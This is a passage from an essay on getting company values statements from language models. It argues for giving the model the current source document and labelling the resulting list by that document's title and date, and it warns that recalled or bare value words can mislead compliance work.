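As the objection says, recall does no harm in itself here. But if the published statement is the target, the developer should give the model the current document, as in the IBM procedure, because what the model recalls may be outdated or incomplete.

The model may also recall the wrong list. Ten percent of the organisations in the MIT Sloan Management Review study published two or more sets of values, under different names, on different parts of their websites. Codes of conduct emphasise integrity, honesty, fairness and obeying the law, while statements on recruitment pages often include respect, diversity, learning and caring. A compliance officer needs the values in the code, but a model asked for "the company's values" might give the ones from the recruitment page.

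Value words can also mislead without their explanations. The biotechnology company Biogen lists "pioneering" as part of its culture and explains that this includes being open about what staff do not know. A chatbot given only the word "pioneering" might make bold claims, which would be close to the opposite of that openness. Even if the model is given the full document, someone needs to check how it applies it, since *Same Text, Different Numbers* found that models can score the same text quite differently.

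The finished list should carry the document's title and date, such as "values in the code of conduct, March 2026". Calling it "what people at this company value" would require evidence from employees. Compliance auditors also need this distinction, because they have to know how staff behave as well as what the rules are. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Barclays all published ethics or integrity among their core values in the years before their wrongdoing was exposed, so an auditor who treated a recalled list as evidence of conduct would have had no reason to suspect any of them.
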